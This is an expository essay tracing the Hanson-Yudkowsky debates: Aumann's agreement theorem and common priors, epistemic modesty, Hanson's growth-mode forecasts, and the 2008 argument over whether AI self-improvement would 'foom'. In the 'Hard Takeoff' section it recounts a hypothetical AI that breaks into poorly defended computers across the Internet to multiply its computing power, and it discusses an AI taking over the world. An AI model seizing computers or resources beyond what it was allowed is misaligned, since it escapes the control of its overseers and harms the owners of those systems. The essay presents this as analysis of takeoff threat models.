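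Hanson applied this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Each must think that his own prior would have favored a finite universe only if a finite universe really were more likely, and that the other's prior doesn't depend on the truth in this way. Neither can believe that their priors were equally likely to have been swapped whatever the size of the universe. The ordinary rules of genetic inheritance don't link priors to the size of the universe, so an astronomer who accepts those rules can't use his genes to justify the disagreement.

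This is a good argument against someone who says he just has a different prior. But it doesn't prove that all rational people have the same prior, because a person can satisfy Hanson's equation by believing that his prior had special origins. Hanson needs biology to make that belief implausible. Shackel objected on the blog that biology assumes a material world with causes in it, so probability theory alone can't settle the matter. Bostrom leaned toward a compromise. He doubted that reason determines a single correct prior, but thought that learning that evolution had produced people with other priors was evidence, and might bring their opinions closer together.

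The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström raised a more basic doubt in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013). He had some sympathy with the idea that people with the same evidence should have the same beliefs, but nobody has identified the correct prior to be born with. The only candidate he knew of was the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express, and he found the arguments for it unconvincing. He therefore saw no compelling reason to call anyone irrational simply for having a different prior from someone else.

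Part of Hanson's argument still holds, because he doesn't need to know the correct prior to ask why people prefer their own. But if both people give up their priors, they still have to choose a new one, and his argument doesn't include a method for choosing it. They could average their old priors, though they might disagree about the weights. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a later essay on the paper, calls the argument "not clearly right" but worth careful consideration.

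### The argument on the blog

Hanson applied the theory to philosophers eight days after the blog opened. In *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis*, Hanson (2006) criticized two people who had disagreed with David Lewis, who he guessed was the most important philosopher of the past half century. Peter van Inwagen admitted that Lewis perfectly understood his arguments about free will and still rejected them. His best guess was that he had an insight that Lewis lacked and that he couldn't communicate. Phillip Bricker disagreed with Lewis about whether other possible worlds are as real as ours. He called himself an "epistemic chauvinist" and concluded that the light of reason shone on him and not on his opponents. Hanson considered both clear cases of bias.

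Bricker replied in the comments that Hanson had caricatured him. He had defended his view for more than 16,000 words in his paper, and very few philosophers accepted Lewis's position on possible worlds anyway. Hanson agreed that wide support for the paper's conclusion would count in Bricker's favor. Another reader pointed out that van Inwagen and Lewis were equals by any outside measure, so Hanson could just as well have warned people not to disagree with van Inwagen. That is a fair criticism of the title, but if the two were equals, Hanson could still say both were too confident.

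In *Reasonable Disagreement*, Shackel (2006) wrote the defense he thought van Inwagen could have made. He argued that the evidence philosophers can share doesn't explain all their disagreements, so they must also have evidence they can't communicate. Some of that evidence is real insight and some is error, and they can't tell which is which. Van Inwagen and Lewis had each considered everything they knew to be relevant, and neither could say anything that exposed a mistake in the other's supposed insights, so Shackel concluded that they could reasonably disagree.

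Hanson pointed out in the comments that if insight and error feel the same, van Inwagen has no reason to assume that he has the insight and Lewis has the error. He added that if van Inwagen had an unusually strong hunch, he could say so, and Lewis should then change his mind. Guy Kahane, another Oxford philosopher, replied that van Inwagen had a belief, not merely a hunch, and that people are entitled to reason from their beliefs without first refuting everyone who doubts them, just as they can know that they have two hands without refuting the skeptic. But many able philosophers doubt van Inwagen's view of free will, whereas few people doubt that they have hands.

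Shackel then argued that if Bayesianism implies that people can't reasonably disagree, it must be wrong, because they obviously do. Yudkowsky answered that this begged the question, because most known fallacies also feel reasonable to the people who commit them. Shackel thought Yudkowsky was begging the question too, by assuming that Bayesianism was the right standard. After a philosophy conference, a blogger at Econlib later complained, much as Hanson had, that few philosophers gave any weight to disagreement from smart, well-informed people.

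In *Agreeing to Agree*, posted on December 10, Finney (2006) called Aumann's theorem probably the most surprising and challenging result in the study of bias. In his summary, "mutually respectful, honest and rational debaters" can't disagree about facts once they know each other's opinions. This is easier to read than Aumann's version, but it leaves out the common prior. It also implies that knowing each other's opinions is enough to rule out disagreement, but Aumann's four-state example shows that it isn't.

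Finney made the intuition clearer in a later comment. Suppose you know only that A and B disagree, so you have no reason to favor either one. If you then learn only that you are A, why should that make A more likely to be right?

### Yudkowsky's exceptions

Yudkowsky published "The Modesty Argument" on the same day as Finney's post. LessWrong defines the modesty argument as the claim that rational agents who have common knowledge of a disagreement about a simple fact should each move their estimates toward the other's until they agree. Yudkowsky thought this was often good advice but not a general rule.

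He had several counterexamples. A biologist shouldn't move toward a creationist's view, even though each thinks the other is the fool. Someone who is awake shouldn't doubt it just because dreamers also believe they are awake. Verizon, the phone company, quoted a customer a rate of 0.002 cents and charged him 0.002 dollars, a hundred times as much. Its staff kept insisting that the amounts were the same, but the customer had no reason to move toward their view.

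Yudkowsky also doubted that Aumann's theorem supported the rule. Ideal Bayesians agree because of how they process evidence, and he thought that people who force themselves to agree copy the result without the process that makes it valuable. An example from Finney helps to show this. Two coins have both landed heads, and two people each see a different one. The first coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and the second is fair, so the person who saw the first puts the chance of two heads at 50 percent, and the person who saw the second puts it at 60. When they compare estimates, both go to 100 percent. A rule requiring them to settle at 55 would make them less accurate.

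Hanson answered that he could criticize a mistake without knowing the perfect correction. If someone gives an event a 30 percent chance of happening and a 90 percent chance of not happening, the numbers are wrong because they add up to 120 percent. Scaling them down to 25 and 75 may not give the best estimate, but it removes the contradiction. He saw moving to a middle opinion as the same kind of partial correction. He then asked how people could tell that they were in one of Yudkowsky's special cases, since they are far too quick to think so. He suspected that Verizon was probably right in most of its disputes.

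A commenter named Carl sensibly answered that a person can look for independent signs of who reasons better, such as mathematics scores or knowledge of the subject, and can ask whether the other side has a motive not to admit a mistake. The Verizon customer could pass that test. Nobody on the blog had much data on how far such signs can be trusted, which is a question for research.

### The case against modesty in 2017

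LessWrong readers mostly remembered the argument as Yudkowsky's. According to LessWrong's edit history, he moved a note reading "EY disapproves" out of the main article in July 2009. But the community also kept part of Finney's approach. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the habit of separating "impressions" from "beliefs" to the discussion under a post Finney wrote for Overcoming Bias in 2008. An impression is what someone's own evidence suggests to them, and a belief is what they conclude after taking other people's views into account. The distinction lets people defer to others without hiding what they noticed themselves.

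Yudkowsky returned to the subject in his short 2017 book, *Inadequate Equilibria*. He distinguished humility, or guarding against overconfidence, from "modest epistemology," the view that people should not trust their own judgment over that of others in general. He thought modesty often stopped people from trying things they could easily test. To decide when to trust experts, he looked at whether their institutions rewarded them for being right. He thought the Bank of Japan did not, and he had sided with critics who said its monetary policy was too tight. He also described treating his wife's winter depression with far more artificial light than usual.

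The book prompted *Epistemic modesty* (2017), written without knowledge of Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty*, which had made very similar points a few days earlier. Lewis argued that a person's probability already summarizes the considerations he knows about, so someone who averages his view with another person's and then adjusts the average toward his own is counting his own view twice.

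He also argued from betting. Suppose Adam will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if some claim is true, and Beatrice will sell him one for 30. A third person can buy from Beatrice, sell to Adam and make 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. Adam and Beatrice lose that money as a pair, but the argument is less persuasive to either of them individually, because each expects to come out ahead.

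One commenter on the essay called Yudkowsky's examples weak. Yudkowsky had taken the argument about the Bank of Japan from a recognized authority, the medical case involved one patient, and the book also reported a bet that went badly. The commenter wanted a clear track record, since even a bad rule will sometimes beat the experts. This is a strong objection. Yudkowsky's test can show that experts have poor incentives, but a critic with better incentives can still be wrong, and only a record of many predictions would show how often.

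Hanson did not change his position either. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors* (Hanson 2018), he restated his argument without mentioning Yudkowsky's book. He noted that his 2006 paper had appeared after eight rejections and had collected 17 citations in twelve years. If someone stuck a probe into your brain and randomly changed your prior, he wrote, you would probably want to reverse the change. Anyone who claims to see further than the experts because he has a better prior still has to explain how he got that prior.

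### Two people who knew the theorem

Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement about AI would soon become a difficult case for the theory. They had been arguing about the subject since 1998 and would argue publicly for much of late 2008, with plenty of time to exchange evidence and learn each other's views. Both admired Bayesian reasoning and knew Aumann's result well. Häggström pointed out that, by their own idea of a rational Bayesian, persistent disagreement was a sign that at least one of them was irrational. He thought Yudkowsky tended "to obsess over this."

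Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had an easy excuse for disagreeing with the other. Hanson had argued that different priors need a justified origin, so he couldn't simply say that his differed from Yudkowsky's. If he claimed to be the better reasoner, he had to show that this wasn't the self-favoring belief that he and Cowen had found in other people. Yudkowsky had left himself more room by rejecting modesty as a general rule. But in the comments under his 2006 post, he said that with "a perceived equal" he would follow the modest procedure, in which two people present their arguments and then treat any remaining disagreement as evidence. He could dismiss a creationist or a Verizon representative, but Hanson was much harder to dismiss, and the two later had to explain why they still disagreed.

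## Summer 2008 and two ways to forecast machine intelligence

Hanson and Yudkowsky took up AI again in June 2008, starting with how to forecast it. Hanson extrapolated from patterns in the history of economic growth. Yudkowsky asked what causes progress and what would happen if that cause changed. Both thought machine intelligence could transform the world, but Hanson's method suggested that most of the economy would speed up together, while Yudkowsky's allowed for a single AI to leave everyone else behind.

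### Two million years of growth

Hanson had been working on his method for a decade. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message to the Extropians, he wrote that the history of the world economy looked like a series of *growth modes*, long periods of roughly constant exponential growth. In the current mode, the economy doubled every 15 years. He thought it might move to a faster mode within 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

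He gave the details in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998). The May 2000 revision uses 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, going back to two million B.C. Nobody measured output for nearly all of that time, so the economic historian Brad DeLong had estimated it from population. The only figures Hanson had for the period before 10,000 B.C. were populations of about 10,000 in two million B.C. and about half a million in 750,000 B.C.

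To combine an old mode with a new one, he used a standard formula from economics:

*C* = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

Here *x* is what the old mode produces, *y* is what the new one produces, and *a* controls how sharp the change is. If *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. A very large *a* makes the economy switch suddenly to the faster mode, and an *a* close to 0 makes the change very slow. The best fit for farming was 2.4, a fairly sharp change, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for land. For industry it was only 0.094.

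Hanson put the growth of animal brains before the three economic modes for comparison. He later gave rounder numbers to a wider audience in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in the June 2008 special issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

| Growth mode | Doubling time in the paper | Speed-up over previous mode | Doubling time in the article | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
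| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | – | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times | about 15 years | about 60 times |

The two figures for industry differ because the paper's formula treats the industrial transition as unfinished. The doubling time was fifteen years when Hanson wrote, and the formula projected that it would fall toward 6.3 years.

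Hanson projected the next mode by assuming that it would outpace industry by about as much as earlier modes had outpaced their predecessors. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, and dividing that by each of the three speed-ups in the paper gives a new doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate," but much of the precision comes from his choice of formula. He also tried a sum of four exponential curves, which fit the data almost as well. That version splits the industrial revolution into two smaller speed-ups, and the same reasoning then gives estimates from about three weeks to four years. His preferred formula also implied that the doubling time of world output would fall toward six years, but output has since grown by roughly 3 percent a year, a rate at which doubling takes more than 20 years.

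Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting the next century. World product grew 37-fold, while the simple sum predicted 35-fold and the preferred formula 22-fold. This is a fair check on how the models handle a transition that has already started, but it can't show whether they would predict a new one. In May 2000 Hanson found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century, but in the December version he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" one (Hanson 2000).

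The magazine article made a bolder prediction, that the economy would soon double "in somewhere from a week to a month." The numbers printed beside it give a longer range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). Dividing the paper's 6.3 years by the same factors gives 9 to 38 days, which does fit the prediction.

Hanson estimated the date of the next transition by counting doublings in earlier eras. The economy had doubled nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so by that standard the next transition was already overdue. Brains had doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, and if industry also lasted for 16 doublings, he expected the change by around 2075. Six more doublings at 15 years each would take until 2098, so the 2075 date seems to assume faster industrial growth.

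Hanson then asked what could cause such a jump. In rich countries about two-thirds of income goes directly to wages, so he argued that only something that replaced or greatly improved human labor would have a large enough effect. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing cheaper, which was less than a tenth of the American economy. His candidate was machine intelligence, most likely in the form of brain emulations.

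On the blog, Hanson said the article's opening was a bit too bold. His last draft had said that a great discontinuity "may" be coming, but the printed version said he expected one. The whole issue saddened him because people who disagreed about the singularity rarely answered one another. He wrote that he could offer to engage them but feared he was too low in status to be worth the bother.

### The outside view

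In mid-June Hanson explained on the blog why so few events stand out in his data. Most innovations are small and add up to steady growth. The exceptions are *meta-innovations*, which change how fast other innovations accumulate. He counted four: animal brains, human brains, farming and industry. The first farmers weren't much better at making a living than their parents, but they improved faster. Hanson noted that his data covered only innovations that made the world as a whole more productive, so he couldn't use it to rule out a huge "predatory" innovation that let one group gain at everyone else's expense, as an AI that took over the world could easily do.

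Five days later he gave his method a name from psychology. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo had distinguished two kinds of forecast in 1993. With an *inside view*, the forecaster considers the plan, the obstacles and how events might unfold in the case at hand. With an *outside view*, she looks at the statistics of similar past cases. For example, a Christmas shopper who lists the shops and adds up the hours may expect to finish a week early. If she finished on December 24 in each of the last five years, December 24 is probably a better guess, because her plan leaves out the delays she can't foresee.

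In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson complained that nearly everyone who wrote about the singularity took an inside view, forgetting how quickly errors pile up in a detailed story. He offered his four transitions as the class of similar cases. He also used them to argue against the worry that an AI in some basement might take over the world within weeks, since the advantage gained by those who started a new growth mode seemed to have shrunk each time.

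He suggested several reasons. Fewer generations now pass in each doubling time, so the leaders have less time to displace other people. People can also copy an insight instead of losing out to whoever has it, and economies depend on each other more. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a good deal relative to outsiders. One commenter objected that rivals could study a farm or a factory, whereas an AI's owners could keep its code on a server where nobody could copy it.

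Hanson ended by telling readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next singularity as an exception. This annoyed Yudkowsky enough that he replied with a parable.

In *The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Plato and another speaker debate how far a forecaster can rely on past cases. Someone who has watched many people sleep can predict that the next person will sleep for about eight hours. He should be less sure about a cat, and much less sure if he compares sleep with death. Plato asks whether every software manager will then claim that his project is as different from all others as a cat is from a human. The other speaker replies that such managers are fools. He is right about the managers, but a forecaster still needs some way to tell when his own case really is that different.

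Hanson answered in the comments that he hadn't meant that outside views always win, only that people neglect them.

### Which past cases count

An outside view requires a reference class, a set of past cases treated as similar. Yudkowsky returned to the problem of choosing one in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010). A LessWrong user, taw, had put the singularity in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had a success rate of zero. Hanson had put it in a class with farming and industry and concluded that a singularity might be overdue. Yudkowsky called such arguments "reference class tennis." He thought outside views worked when a forecaster had a dozen examples that were as similar to the new case as they were to each other. Hanson thought it was unfair to suggest that he used his projection to end the argument, since he had spent far more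 time than most people on the details of Yudkowsky's case.

Hanson defended his choice of cases in a November 2008 post, now in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), an e-book of their exchange. He argued that two things don't have to be alike in every way for a comparison to be useful. A hammer's color, for example, doesn't affect how hard it is to carry, but it matters a lot if someone wants to hang it on a wall. He said his categories came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had assumed most of his conclusion by giving self-improving AI the same name, "singularity," as farming and industry.

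Hanson's list has also changed. In the 2008 posts it starts with animal brains. By 2022, in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson was starting with natural selection and crediting the human transition to culture. The forecast doesn't change much, but the revision suggests that the choice of historical cases isn't obvious.

Häggström, the statistician, was unconvinced for different reasons. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, he objected that the data set is too small and that Hanson says too little about what mechanism would make the pattern continue. The first objection is hard to answer because the three economic modes give only two speed-ups. To get a third, Hanson has to compare the growth of brains with the growth of economies, and he admits in his own paper that these aren't directly comparable.

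In the paper he suggested part of a mechanism, which is that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. That could explain why transitions happen at all, but not why each should speed up growth by a similar factor.

Some economists now question whether growth is exponential even between transitions. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2023) found that total factor productivity rises by roughly equal amounts, not equal percentages, with larger steps starting around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) again found strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods. These results don't refute Hanson's model, because world product also depends on population and capital, but Philippon's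 dates suggest three transitions where Hanson has a single industrial one.

### Yudkowsky's history of optimization

Yudkowsky offered his own history on June 23 in "Optimization and the Singularity," which the e-book includes as "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion." He defined the power of a mind as its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Car parts put together at random would almost certainly not make anything that could carry a passenger. An *optimization process* reliably produces improbable things like a working car. Yudkowsky sometimes measured the improbability in bits. A result with 40 bits of optimization would turn up about once in a trillion random tries, because 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion.

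By this definition, natural selection and human thought are both optimization processes. Yudkowsky called the thing a process improves the object level, and the process itself the meta level. Cats, for example, are a product of evolution but don't change how it works, and everything a cat learns is lost when it dies. Evolution's products have rarely altered evolution itself. Yudkowsky's main example of one that did was sex, which let genes recombine.

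Human brains changed the rate of progress because people can design many kinds of things and pass on what they learn. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything much. Yet, as Yudkowsky had already argued in 1998, people haven't redesigned the brain that does this work. Writing and science help them use it better, but he thought their effect on the brain was shallow. He compared history to a jumper who keeps leaping to better islands but never changes his legs.

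Yudkowsky expected an AI that could improve its own design to break the historical pattern. He thought Hanson was wrong to plot results against time, and wanted to plot them against the amount of optimization that went into them, since that amount would itself grow once the AI began improving itself.

He imagined that the next big invention was instead a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. He could believe that the economy would then double every seven years, but not that the drugs and a superintelligent AI would both lead to a doubling time of one month. Hanson replied that he hadn't claimed this. His estimate covered whatever innovation came next, and he was unsure how the growth rate would depend on which one it was.

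### A test against history

Hanson replied the same day in "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism." He took Yudkowsky to be arguing that new optimizers, such as natural selection or the human brain with its culture, should cause the biggest changes in growth. On this reading, improvements to an optimizer, such as sex, writing or science, should cause smaller changes, and all other innovations the smallest.

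To check this against the record, Hanson listed five dramatic events from the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of them belonged in Yudkowsky's middle group, and none in the top one. More recently, humans, farming and industry had produced speed-ups of similar size, though Yudkowsky's theory implied that the one from humans should have been much larger.

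Hanson also doubted that writing explained the rise of farming or that scientific thinking explained the rise of industry. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help much with crops. Scientific thinking had come and gone in many places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry had needed networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

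His point about farming is persuasive. The comparison between humans and farming is weaker because it again uses brain growth to measure how fast things changed before humans.

Yudkowsky thought Hanson had read too much into his post. He hadn't thought of farming when he wrote it. On reflection, he said that farming mattered because it fed a hundred times as many people, who could do more thinking in total, and later produced the surpluses that supported cities and specialists. Hanson then asked why, if changes at the meta level didn't cause the speed-ups of the past, anyone should expect one to cause a speed-up in the future.

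Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer that November in "Observing Optimization," where he argued that growth is a poor measure of how well a process is searching. In his example, evolution produces a new kind of wolf that uses 10 percent more energy and hunts 20 percent better. It may replace the old kind, though the same supply of rabbits will then support fewer wolves. He would rather measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, but fossils seldom show that. Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his ideas to the historical record, he needed some other data. Yudkowsky said that depended on how precise a prediction he wanted. Forecasting the next doubling time requires a close fit to data, but he only wanted to say whether a slow takeoff was likely.

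### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky had set out this more modest standard a few days earlier in "The Weak Inside View." He admitted that he had never thought of checking his theory against growth curves until Hanson suggested it at a conference in Oxford. It had seemed to him like something only an economist would try.

Yudkowsky divided forecasting problems by how well people understand the causes. Engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before anyone has launched one, because they can predict each part precisely. For an ordinary project full of unforeseen trouble, the record of similar projects is a better guide. When the causes are changing, he thought, neither method works, and the best anyone can do is picture the new causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side.

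Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power. Human engineers produce that trend, and their neurons have always run at the same speed. He was confident that if minds a million times faster did the engineering, progress would speed up, though he wouldn't say by how much. He said he would be "downright indignant" if it slowed down.

This is a convincing argument for a great acceleration, but Hanson expected one too. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one AI would get most of the benefit, and faster engineers alone don't settle that. Häggström, who found Yudkowsky somewhat more persuasive overall, compared him to climate scientists, who reason from mechanisms, and Hanson to skeptics who look only at a temperature series. He immediately called the comparison unfair to Hanson and even more unfair to climate science, whose models have passed far better tests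 than Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if his series of growth modes stopped. Hanson gave that a probability between a quarter and a half, which he described as "only one or two bits of surprise." He then asked Yudkowsky to give the inside view by explaining why he thought hand-coded AI was likely within a few decades, and why he expected a single machine that could suddenly take over the world.

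## Late 2008 and whether self-improvement would run away

Hanson had started the autumn's argument on November 12, 2008, with "Fund UberTool?", a post about an imaginary company. The post opens the e-book by Hanson and Yudkowsky. UberTool Corp has found a set of tools that help improve one another. Tool A helps improve tool B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. When the loop is short and each step helps a lot, the whole set can improve very quickly. Hanson thought such bursts usually ran out soon, and he counted at most three in history big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

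UberTool plans to spend millions on a burst of its own. It may sell a few minor patents but will keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists and say what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need an invention on the scale of brains or farming, with some safety margin. He added that he would be suspicious of founders who talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in such a plan wouldn't talk that way.

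Hanson's real-life candidate for runaway self-improvement was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. He led a skilled team that did this for years. In 1968 he showed the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson noted that the tools hadn't made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. He doubted that a look at modern software would have changed much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs would pull away from the world if Engelbart's team couldn't.

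The test is imperfect because the team lost its funding. But it had years to benefit from its own tools before that, and some sign of a runaway process should have appeared by then.

### What Engelbart's tools couldn't reach

Yudkowsky's first reaction was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" Then he read the opening of Engelbart's 1962 paper and saw that Engelbart had wanted to make people smarter. His reply, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive," appeared on November 26.

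He argued that Engelbart had underestimated how much thinking goes on where people can't observe it. If Engelbart believed that a fifth of the labor of writing went into fighting the typewriter, but the true figure was a fiftieth, then cutting and pasting on a screen would make a writer about 2 percent more productive instead of 20, because the computer wouldn't help with thinking up good sentences. For the same reason, it would do little to help people invent better computers.

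Hanson added that a small group gets most of its technology from other people. If UberTool creates 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by only half a percent. Yudkowsky granted that computer mice came into use around the world, but this happened slowly and for everybody.

Hanson found some of this hard to believe, and asked whether Yudkowsky really thought an office worker with modern computers was only 10 percent more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky said he was counting only the part of the gain that goes into making still better tools, and most office work contributes nothing to that.

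This is a good explanation of why Engelbart failed. It also means Yudkowsky has to show that an AI could improve the hidden part of thinking that Engelbart's tools did not change.

### Cascades, cycles and insight

In two posts on November 24 and 25, Yudkowsky listed ways in which steady effort can produce sudden jumps. In a *cascade*, one development makes a different one possible. For example, farming led to settled trade, trade led to debts, and people started writing to keep track of the debts. He guessed that something similar had happened among our ancestors, but not among chimpanzees, with better models of other minds leading to language, politics and more pressure to be clever.

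A *cycle* is more regular, because the output of a process becomes its input. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built in a squash court in Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Whether the reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of new splits that each split causes. On December 2, 1942, Fermi's team slowly pulled out the last control rod until *k* reached 1.0006. The neutron intensity then doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the reactor run for 28 minutes, enough for 14 doublings, or an increase by a factor of about 16,000. If *k* had been 0.9994, each initial split would have led to about 1,700 in all before the reaction died out.

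Yudkowsky used *k* as a metaphor for the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. He illustrated a low value with an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Suppose it makes itself 20 percent faster, and the time it saves lets it find another 20 percent of that gain, and so on. The total speed is then

1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1.25,

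so it ends up 25 percent faster and stays there.

Yudkowsky himself said the comparison was inexact, because an AI needs a new idea for each improvement rather than repeating the same step as neutrons do. The speed also depends on how long each round takes, as well as on *k*. At a *k* of 1.0006, output takes more than a thousand rounds to double, and Yudkowsky later pointed out that in a plutonium accident this could happen in a tenth of a second. Nobody had measured either *k* or the length of a round for a self-improving AI.

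The debate had one actual program to discuss, Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. Eurisko worked with rules of thumb and could modify them, including the ones it used to modify other rules. For instance, it began with "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes." It designed space fleets for a war game called Traveller and became champion without having played a human before. Then its progress stalled, even though Lenat had helped by pruning its rules. Yudkowsky blamed a lack of insight, by which he meant knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Hanson pointed out that Lenat had his own theory, which was why he had moved on to Cyc, a huge database of commonsense knowledge that Yudkowsky thought was hopeless.

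Hanson accepted that insights vary in scope, but thought that a few are broad and many are narrow. In a February 2010 post, he illustrated this with cities. One could imagine a brilliant theory of cities that let its discoverers build a city worth trillions and use the money to find a better theory. Nobody worries about this, he argued, because a city's success depends mostly on many details that people have got right over time. He expected minds to depend on many such details too.

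### Recursion, and the evidence from evolution

On December 1, in "Recursive Self-Improvement," Yudkowsky returned to his point from June that people have never redesigned the brains they think with. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI uses the old method in its own thinking, it can install the new one and take on the next problem with a better mind. Yudkowsky reserved the word *recursion* for this kind of loop.

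Yudkowsky expected an AI improving itself to cause a "foom," a takeoff that is both local and very fast, taking weeks or hours. He noted that most people objected to the speed, whereas Hanson mainly objected to the idea that it would happen in one place.

Yudkowsky used evolution to argue that self-improvement would be fast. Natural selection had acted on our ancestors' brains with roughly constant pressure and no insight. If good designs had been getting much harder to find, progress should have slowed, yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human intelligence also did not require an enormous brain. Our brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and our prefrontal cortex about six times. Yudkowsky concluded that the search for better brains had not run into diminishing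 returns, at least up to the human level.

Hanson said that the fourfold difference between human and chimpanzee brains was far from enough to establish this. He told Yudkowsky that the result looked publishable but that a journal would want more analysis. Yudkowsky gave a more careful reading in *New report*, his announcement of the 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics." He took the growth of hominid brains as evidence that a bigger brain had brought rising returns in *fitness*, presumably because its wiring had improved, but said it was not direct evidence of how intelligence scales with brain size.

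Even if the returns held up for natural selection, an intelligent designer may use up the easy improvements first, as Hanson argued in 1998 and again in 2008. Yudkowsky called this a fairy tale and asked why the easy improvements should run out just when an AI reached the human level. The question is fair, since the human brain isn't obviously the upper limit. But Hanson's argument didn't require returns to stop at that level, because they could shrink gradually from any starting point.

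### More uranium on the pile

"Hard Takeoff," posted on December 2, argued that self-improvement could also speed up because an AI acquired more hardware, with little need for clever redesign. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors whose planned improvements to itself will take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the Internet, or legally rents a large number, and has ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if it uses this power so badly that it improves itself only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement to its code applies to ten thousand times as much hardware. He compared this to adding uranium to an atomic pile. The atoms behave as before, but each neutron has more of them to hit, so a reaction that would have died out can sustain itself.

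He suspected that ordinary computers also had unused speed. A processor of the time ran at about two billion steps a second, whereas a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. If programmers learned to make fast serial hardware think well, the speed of thought might jump. He also expected a jump once an AI could do AI research as people do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

Yudkowsky didn't think that more hardware would help a bad design, and said he wouldn't fear Cyc on a computer the size of the Moon. The scenario also requires a lot of computing power that the AI isn't using yet. The next day, Yudkowsky considered an AI that was poor at improving itself and either already used huge amounts of hardware or gained little from having more. Its programmers might push it fairly smoothly to average human ability. He thought this unlikely and said it would be some evidence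 against his view. But he said his analysis would be wrong if programmers pushed an AI somewhat past the level of a very smart human and it kept improving smoothly, with no explosion.

### Two equations

By then Hanson and Yudkowsky were using the word "recursion" differently. Hanson applied it to any loop in which one kind of growth helps another. Better transport, for example, lets people trade over longer distances, which supports more specialists, some of whom improve transport. Economists know many such loops, and most don't lead to ever faster growth.

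Yudkowsky tried to separate the cases on December 5 in "Sustained Strong Recursion." The post starts with a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. The friend buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there, which is roughly what happened to the compiler.

Suppose instead that he starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest. His holdings, *y*, then grow by 4 percent a year:

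d*y*/d*t* = 0.04*y*

Dividing by *y* and integrating gives ln *y* = 0.04*t* + constant, and since he starts with $100,000,

*y* = 100,000 × *e*^(0.04*t*).

The money doubles about every 17 years for as long as he keeps this up. More money earns more interest, which is real feedback, but the doubling time never gets shorter.

Yudkowsky used Moore's law as an example, taking it to mean that computer speed doubles every 18 months. Intel's engineers already used computers to help design chips, but he guessed that the doubling time might rise only to 19 months if they had to use ten-year-old machines, and might fall to 17 if they had machines from ten years in the future. He was open to correction from anyone at Intel.

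Now suppose that the engineers are brain emulations running on the chips they design. Let *t* be calendar time and *y* the working time that the engineers have experienced. If chip speed depends exponentially on the work they have put in, and they think at the speed of the chips, then in suitable units

d*y*/d*t* = *e*^*y*.

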